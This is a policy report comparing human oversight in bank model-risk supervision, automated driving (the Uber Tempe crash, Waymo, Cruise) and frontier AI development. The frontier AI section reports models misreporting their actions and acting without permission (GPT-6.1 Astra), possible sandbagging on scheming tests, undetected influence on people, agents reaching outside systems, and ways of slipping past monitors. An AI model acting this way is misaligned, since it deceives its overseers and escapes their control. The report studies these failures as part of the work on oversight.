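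In April the OCC said that the agencies planned to publish a request for information "in the near future", asking about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular. The request was still planned on 9 July, according to the consultancy CRA's note *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies had apparently not published it by late November. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request by the FDIC about its examinations of banks' information technology.

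### The OCC's questions about AI agents

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not just for machines cleverer than people. The OCC wrote the framework with help from AI, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

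Examiners are to judge an AI system more by what could happen if it fails and how much it can do on its own than by how advanced it is. A simple program that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated one that drafts internal memos. Examiners can ask what the bank allows the system to do, who watches it, how the bank would stop it and how the bank knows that its controls work. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. An agent that handles 99.99% of a million payments correctly still gets 100 wrong, and the harm depends on whether those are $20 refunds or $2 million transfers.

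The framework is also more specific about human oversight than SR 26-2. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*, a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject, change or stop what the system does, so clicking a button isn't enough. Suppose an AI agent recommends which payments to release after a fraud alert, and one employee approves 600 releases in an eight-hour day, which gives her 48 seconds for each. An examiner could doubt that she is checking them properly without understanding how the agent works.

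Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements. It sets out four illustrative levels of risk but no fixed controls for any of them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). Examiners can still question banks. In October, sources told Reuters that the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks how they limit AI agents, track their decisions and shut them down (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

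### Leashes and paperwork

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum make the general case for this kind of supervision in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which they compare to guardrails along a road. They prefer management-based regulation, which requires firms to find, monitor and reduce their own risks. They compare it to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom of movement but protects people only while someone holds it.

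Banking fits their argument well. A bank uses models for tasks as different as predicting defaults, estimating trading losses and looking for money laundering, and it knows those models far better than an examiner who visits for a few weeks.

Banks may learn to produce the documents without managing the risk. JPMorgan had risk limits, a review group and a written plan to fix the model's weaknesses. An examiner who checked only that these existed would have found them all.

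Detailed requirements can take reviewers' time away from the riskiest models. If a bank has 400 models and each yearly review takes one person two weeks, the reviews take 800 weeks a year, the full-time work of about 17 people. Some of those people could do more good by spending three months on the model behind a $150 billion portfolio. This is the best argument for dropping the yearly review, but it depends on banks moving the time to their riskiest models instead of cutting staff.

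Supervisors would have to check whether they do, which is harder when a bank can't be criticised for departing from the guidance. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the three agencies to reverse policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers. Examiners also need evidence that a bank can't produce just by writing more documents. They could ask which models the reviewers rejected or restricted in the past year, and whether the bank made the promised repairs on time.

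Examiners could also list every model change that affected a risk limit and count how many lowered the measured risk. Some of those changes will be real improvements, because old models can be too cautious. But if 18 of 20 changes lowered the measured risk, an examiner should ask who requested them and whether the office that benefited was close to its limit at the time.

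## Automated driving: from a supervising driver to a safety case

A bank's reviewer can spend weeks questioning a model, but someone supervising an automated car may have two seconds to notice that it is about to hit a pedestrian. Regulators can respond by requiring a driver who watches the road and takes over when the software fails, or by allowing a car with no driver if the company first shows that the car doesn't need one.

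Engineers use a scale of automation from 0 to 5, written by the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch constantly. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car alerts them. A Level 4 car doesn't need a human to take over within the conditions its developers planned for, such as certain streets in certain weather.

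A car's automation level doesn't show whether anyone can safely stop watching it. In 2018 Uber was testing software that did all the driving on mapped routes, which sounds like Level 4, but the company relied on a person to step in during emergencies. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, classifies the car as Level 3.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

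| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classed her as a bicycle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classed her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classed her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay | Looked up about a second before impact |
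| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never identified that she was crossing the road. Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as a new object with no known direction.

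Uber built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and the car covered about 60 feet in that second. If braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared still couldn't prevent a crash after the delay, the software only slowed the car gradually. Braking at the maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to under 20 mph, by a simple calculation that ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

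Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

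### What Uber knew about its operators

The NTSB found that a television show was streaming on Vasquez's phone throughout the trip and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on a company phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, so Vasquez could probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

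The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Improving the software can therefore make the driver less attentive. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

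Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. About five months before the crash, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A camera recorded each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

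Nobody had reported Vasquez, and Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The NTSB found no sign that Uber had reviewed her videos before the crash. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes of the trip. If she looked down this often on other shifts, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of almost any recording would probably have noticed.

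After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. These changes made the car less dependent on one person's attention, which more training for Vasquez would not have done.

### Who took the blame

In March 2019 a prosecutor from another Arizona county found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. According to the law firm Jones Day (2019), her office gave no further explanation. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that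 Uber had made an eventual crash inevitable by sending her out alone.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the crash as a possible example of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest operator takes the blame for a system she only partly controls. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology instead.

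Elish finds the same pattern in aviation. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes badly, only the pilot counts as having failed, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. Uber's delay and late alarm also worked as designed.

The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea. Vasquez had more control than the term suggests, since she could have watched the road and braked. But she didn't choose the one-second delay, switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking or remove the second operator, and nobody was prosecuted for those decisions. Uber had already caught 18 other operators using their phones, so replacing Vasquez would have left much of the danger in place.

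Elish doesn't claim that every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the manufacturer took the blame. The operators could learn of the fault only from patients who complained of pain. Vasquez could see the road, which made her easier to blame.

Ordinary drivers can end up in a similar position with far less training. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation (FIA), warns that people mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones and pay less attention, even though they remain responsible. In 2022 a Tesla driver in California was charged with vehicular manslaughter after his car, on Autopilot, ran a red light and killed two people.

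### Britain's careful and competent driver

According to Elish, Google's self-driving programme changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the handover problem. Removing the supervising driver avoids that problem, but regulators then need another way to decide whether the car is safe enough.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. Under the Act, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The government must write safety principles to guide decisions about whether a vehicle passes. According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes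 Britain's roads safer overall.

These aims can lead to different answers. Suppose average drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and careful, competent ones have two. An automated fleet with three would make the roads safer if it replaced average drivers, but it would still have more injury crashes than careful drivers. The average is easier to beat because it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

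British law already uses "careful and competent" to judge whether a person is driving safely. A court can decide this without a crash rate by asking what a careful driver would have done in the same place. The draft principles also describe behaviour, including how a car should anticipate hazards, interact with other road users and adapt to road conditions. A careful driver who saw something moving across the next lane would probably slow down before working out whether it was a bicycle or a person. Uber's software would fail this test even with an excellent average crash rate.

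The Act also changes who takes the blame. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, although she must respond to a proper request to take over. The company that obtained the authorisation is responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. This would stop a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming its owner for not watching the road. It wouldn't protect an operator like Vasquez, who was testing an unfinished system.

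The government consulted on the ten draft principles from 17 June to 9 September 2026, and BIBA (2026), the trade body for British insurance brokers, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027. As of June 2026, the government had never listed a vehicle as automated under an earlier law from 2018 (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026).

### The UN regulation

The United Nations has moved faster on technical rules. Its forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted a regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as Regulation 185, covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles.

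The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's organised way of finding and reducing risks. UN News (2026) confirms that the management system must be audited and cover the automated driving system's whole life cycle. Manufacturers must also show that their test environments, including simulations, are credible.

The adopted regulation couldn't take effect before the end of 2026, because the treaty behind it gives governments six months to object after the UN formally notifies them. Countries can also choose not to apply it. A parallel text sets similar requirements for countries that belong to a different treaty, including the United States.

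A co-chair of the working group on automated driving told WP.29 that the regulation relies less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring after cars go into use, according to a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs. This makes sense because a company can tune its software to pass a fixed test. A car tuned this way might stop every time for a dummy at a marked crossing but fail to recognise a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

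The management system matters because someone has to keep looking for dangers that the tests leave out. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete a safety management system. Uber expected this to take four to five years, so a regulator can't get the same result by asking for a document shortly before launch.

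### Building a safety case for one fault

A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is acceptably safe in this city", into smaller claims that people can check. One of these might be that the car will stop safely without human help if its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, fails at 45 mph. The company might argue for this claim in four steps.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Objection that could defeat it |
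|---|---|---|
| The car notices the fault within half a second | 300 tests with a disconnected, blocked or faulty lidar | The lidar may send wrong data that look normal |
| The other sensors see far enough to stop | Range measurements by day, at night and in rain | Heavy rain may shorten their range |
| The other sensors keep working | Failure records and separate power supplies | Mud may cover several sensors at once |
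| The car stops in a safe place | Simulated stops and stops on real roads | It may stop on a railway crossing or just after a bend |

The second step depends on how far the car travels before it stops. At speed v, with a delay t before braking and steady braking at a rate a, the distance is:

v × t + v² / (2a)

At 45 mph, or about 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 78 metres to stop. If the remaining sensors have a range of 100 metres in dry weather but only 60 metres in heavy rain, the argument fails in heavy rain. The company could limit the car to 35 mph in heavy rain, which reduces the stopping distance to about 49 metres. It would then need evidence that the car reliably recognises heavy rain.

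The third objection can make a large difference. Suppose the lidar and the cameras each fail once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day, that would happen about once every 27 years. But if only 1% of lidar failures come from mud that also covers the cameras, both would fail together three or four times a year.

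Even if the car notices the fault in all 300 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. The tests also provide little evidence about kinds of fault they didn't include. Uber's software recorded no sensor failures on the Tempe trip, so even a perfect argument about broken sensors would not have prevented that crash.

A safety case for Uber's test car would have had to include the claim that the operator would intervene in time. The obvious evidence on that point was in the videos that supervisors rarely watched. Uber knew that people might cross away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators to look out for them. If someone with the power to stop the tests had read a written safety case critically, they would have found it harder to overlook how much depended on one person paying attention.

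The company must also update the safety case when the car changes. If a supplier replaces the lidar with a cheaper model that takes two seconds to report a fault, the car travels another 30 metres before it starts to brake. A safety management system should ensure that the engineer who approves the new part tells the people responsible for the case.

### How often driverless cars crash

Crash records can show whether driverless cars are as safe on the road as their safety case predicts. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers taxis run by Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's programme. The taxis had driven 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of January 2025. The study compares their crash rates with those of human-driven vehicles of similar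 types on similar roads in the same areas.

Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). They also had about 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, though this figure is less precise because such crashes are rare.

An earlier peer-reviewed study by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead. Waymo's driverless cars led to no injury claims over 3.8 million miles, while the researchers would have expected about four from human drivers in the same areas. This supports the later findings with data that don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

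Both studies had authors who worked for Waymo, and the company supplied the mileage. Independent researchers should repeat the comparisons, but the differences are too large to dismiss solely because of Waymo's involvement. The results apply only to Waymo's cars in the places where they drove, not to another company's software or to a city with heavy snow.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average less than one death over 56.7 million miles. If that rate applied to the streets where Waymo operates, its cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate was lower.

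The studies also used ordinary human drivers as the comparison group, so they are good evidence for Britain's second aim, safer roads overall, but weaker evidence that a car drives like a careful and competent person. If careful drivers have half as many serious crashes as average drivers, a fleet with 85% fewer than average would still be safer than them, but researchers would need to measure careful drivers' crash rate to confirm this.

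### What remains when the driver leaves

These results support letting Waymo's cars drive without constant human supervision in the areas studied, because the cars achieved them without it. Adding a supervisor would also recreate the problem from Tempe, because she would have almost nothing to do for thousands of miles and then a second or two to notice a mistake. She could also cause a crash by grabbing the wheel when the car was right.

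Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for help, for example when a police officer is directing traffic around an accident. The staff can explain the situation while the car waits or continues to drive itself. They couldn't have saved Herzberg in 1.2 seconds, but they can help a stopped car that can't work out a route. The crash figures come from cars with this support, so they don't show what would happen without it.

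Regulators also need the power to get a fault fixed across a whole fleet. In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart, as it was being towed at an odd angle. Two human drivers would be unlikely to misjudge the truck in the same way, but the cars shared the same software. Waymo changed the software and issued a recall, which was the right response even if the cars' average crash rate was low.

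Recalls depend on companies reporting what happened. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is normally the safe response to a crash, so a safety case needs to address situations like this one, where it causes harm. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It later admitted filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

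## Frontier AI developers: from model tests to the organisation around the model

A driverless car has one job, so a regulator can count its crashes and compare them with those of human drivers. The most advanced general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, can each write software, explain a blood test and plan a holiday, and their developers can't list in advance everything people will ask them to do.

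An overall accuracy figure would therefore depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Suppose a model gets 95% of translations right but only 60% of legal questions. It is 91.5% accurate for someone who sends it nine translations for every legal question, but 63.5% accurate for someone who sends it nine legal questions for every translation. Higher accuracy can also make a model more dangerous, for example when someone uses its answers to try to make a biological weapon.

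### What developers test instead

Developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a "High" model and while it develops a "Critical" one. It can therefore release a model with dangerous capabilities if it shows that its safeguards are good enough.

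Developers also test how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something it shouldn't. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after such tests. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. A test that only counted finished tasks might have scored a task done without permission as a success.

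If a model has dangerous capabilities or behaves badly, the case for using it has to include claims about safeguards and staff. For example, the developer may claim that its monitoring would detect a problem and that someone would stop the model in time. A safety case, like the one for a car with a broken lidar, can combine these claims with the test results.

### DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro

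Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers didn't intend. The company's main concern was "scheming", in which a model pursues such aims covertly.

DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, which means knowing and using facts about itself and its surroundings, and stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. It then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If the argument works, DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

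Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They worked mostly from published documents, though DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text doesn't report a reply.

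The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and listing several of the argument's weaknesses. They couldn't tell whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. Bloomfield also helped develop the review method, so the complaint that DeepMind didn't follow its format matters less than the objections to the evidence.

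### What the tests supported

DeepMind gave the model 11 tests of situational awareness. Barrett and colleagues found that nine were variations on the same task, so there were only about three different tests. Suppose a model with dangerous awareness would still fail any one test half the time. It would fail all of 11 independent tests about once in 2,000 tries, but all of three about once in eight.

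The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. Overall, they found moderate evidence that the model did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities in real use, where it might have more tools or a longer memory. They added that a model might do badly on purpose, which DeepMind had acknowledged but not ruled out.

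The results may also go out of date. DeepMind's safety case relies on the model lacking situational awareness, but this ability makes an AI product more useful, so DeepMind has a commercial reason to develop it. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would invalidate it.

Better tests would help, but Barrett and colleagues doubt that testing alone could be enough. They write that for systems capable of severe harm, engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about three billion tests that resemble real use, all without a failure, or 95 years at one test a second.

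### The missing description of oversight

DeepMind based its claim that the model would need exceptional stealth on a comparison with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill.

Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind never explained how this oversight would work in practice. The safety case didn't specify who would review the model's work, who could approve its actions, how quickly someone could intervene, whom they would alert, or how they would shut the model down. It also didn't specify which teams would use the model. Google has about 185,000 employees and runs products such as Search and Android, so "internal deployment" could mean anything from a small experiment to work on software that billions of people use.

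These details can determine whether oversight is possible. If 100 copies of a model each proposed 20 software changes a day, five people each working eight hours would have 72 seconds to check each change. That could still count as what DeepMind calls "default oversight".

The reviewers also doubted that overseeing a model is much like overseeing an employee. Copies of a model can all make the same mistake, as when two Waymo cars hit the same truck. Overseers may trust the model too much. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. If AI systems help write the software that monitors them, the monitoring is no longer an independent check.

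The review gives two examples of severe harm under ordinary oversight. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Both were accidents, and Knight's loss was below the review's own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one change can do enormous damage if ordinary checks miss it, even when nobody is trying to hide it.

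### Why the reviewers wanted evidence about the company

Barrett and colleagues also argued that product tests can't justify deployment without assurance about the company's processes and organisation. They pointed out that aviation, nuclear power and medical devices all require more than product tests.

Developers keep updating their models, so they need a process that triggers new tests after each change. They also need someone to check that the testing software works, staff who are competent to interpret the results, and someone with the power to delay a release when the company is under commercial pressure. Bank supervisors wanted the same kind of influence for the people who challenge a bank's models.

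DeepMind's argument that its model couldn't scheme depended on the organisation as well as on tests, because DeepMind set the level of stealth a model would need by assuming that employees would oversee it properly. DeepMind therefore could not convincingly argue that the quality of its management matters less because the model is unable to scheme. Its main claim also covered harm from any misaligned behaviour, some of which requires no scheming.

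### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that AI agents at several developers reached outside systems during tests in 2026. Developers then had to show that they could control a model before its release as well as after.

On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which its *Safety Systems* page describes as initial guidelines on technical safeguards, operational practices and investigating incidents. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. They recommend checking the training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, isolating the model, and keeping records that nobody can alter. They also recommend a monitoring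 system that alerts a person on call and automatically pauses a run before it does harm.

This puts some of the missing operational detail in writing, so an outsider could ask who was on call and how long the pause took. But OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

By 18 November the company had started using them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. It adds that an internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them, so both bodies could leave a decision unexamined.

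OpenAI also now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had questioned whether a company would gain enough safety from doing this alone to justify the burden, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI did it anyway, but no rule requires its competitors to do the same.

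### Evaluators inside the company

In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI had already tried a limited version. From 21 July to 11 August, the safety research groups METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

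METR and Redwood found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. AI companies worry that evaluators could take their secrets to rivals, which is a fair reason for some redactions. But the evaluators couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed, so readers had no way to judge whether the redactions were fair.

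On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models are good enough |
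| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions that Apollo examines, and that it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

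In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

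Access to employees matters because test results may not show that a manager ignored a warning. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They mainly concern the model and its safeguards, so they do little to meet Barrett and colleagues' demand for assurance about the organisation. Transluce and OpenAI plan a further assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions, which would come closer to meeting that demand.

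### The White House accord

Also on 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord is voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results.

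The board committee and the internal team make this partly a commitment about the firm. But Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what counts as independent. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls and have it examine only a few of them. The gap Desai describes is real, though she runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

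The signatories agreed to meet and set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. On 4 October Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but it currently sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

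### What the law requires

OpenAI's safety cases and the promises of outside evaluation are voluntary too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord, which are also voluntary.

Some duties are legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission enforces this requirement. Both laws concern how the firm manages risk more than any particular test score. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's code of practice,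 a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act.

Illinois SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. Developers won't be able to cancel these audits when they become inconvenient, as they could under a voluntary programme. How much the audits reveal will still depend on what auditors may see, whom they may interview and how much they may publish.

Courts may get involved sooner. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The allegations, which the state still has to prove, are about the company as well as its models.

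### Can good management make up for a model nobody understands?

A developer could set up a safety committee, hire an auditor, keep excellent records and still release a model that nobody understands. JPMorgan's reviewers approved a faulty risk model even though they could read the formulas in its spreadsheet. Nobody can yet check a frontier model's internal calculations that way. If regulators concentrate on the organisation, they may accept good paperwork instead of finding out what the model will do.

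How well monitoring works also depends on the model. OpenAI explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. If the model leaves that out, even a well-staffed monitoring team could miss the behaviour it was hired to find, and the company's procedures would look just as good to an auditor.

Barrett and colleagues don't treat organisation as a substitute for understanding the model. They also criticised DeepMind for not using methods that examine a model's internal workings, because behaviour in a test can't show whether a model lacks an ability or didn't use it. Goodfire will use such methods at OpenAI, but mainly to help the company's own researchers.

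Test scores alone don't determine whether a model is released. Somebody has to choose the tests, decide which results are unacceptable and act on them. OpenAI found problems when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra, but a company more worried about its competitors could have seen the same results and released the model anyway.

Good organisation should therefore justify only the uses that the developer can supervise. A safety committee can't make up for a lack of evidence about what a model would do with open internet access, but reliable monitoring and well-tested isolation might justify using the model on a closed network. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and that the model's own alignment becomes more important as the model gains wider access. Once customers are running the model on their own computers, the developer can do less to contain a mistake, so it needs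 its best evidence about the model before release.

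## Testing whether human oversight works

The EDPS (2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, warns that just adding a human is unlikely to stop an automated system from harming people. To test whether oversight works in a particular case, a regulator can check whether the overseers have what they need to do the job. It can also measure how many errors they correct and how many they add, and compare the result with what the system or the overseers would achieve alone.

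### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power, so that she can change what the system does or what follows from it
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough to recognise a risk and choose a response
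- self-control, so that she can decide what to do and carry it out, which is hard for someone who is exhausted or whose job is too dull to hold her attention
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests proper weight

Suppose a hospital uses software to look for brain bleeds on CT scans, and a radiologist checks its findings. An inspector could test each condition.

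| Condition | What the inspector could do | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Correct a finding on a test scan and follow the correction to the emergency doctor | The doctor has already acted on the software's alert |
| Epistemic access | Show radiologists scans that the software got wrong and ask what is wrong | They can't tell old bleeding from fresh bleeding in the software's display |
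| Self-control | Compare their results at the start and end of a night shift | They catch far fewer errors after eight hours |
| Fitting intentions | Compare how managers treat radiologists who override often and those who never do | Only the ones who override have to explain themselves |

One problem can affect several conditions. Sterz and colleagues note that time pressure can leave an overseer without enough knowledge to decide, or without the power to act if the option to override disappears too quickly. Making her accountable may keep her attentive, but she may leave some errors uncorrected if she has to file a report after every override.

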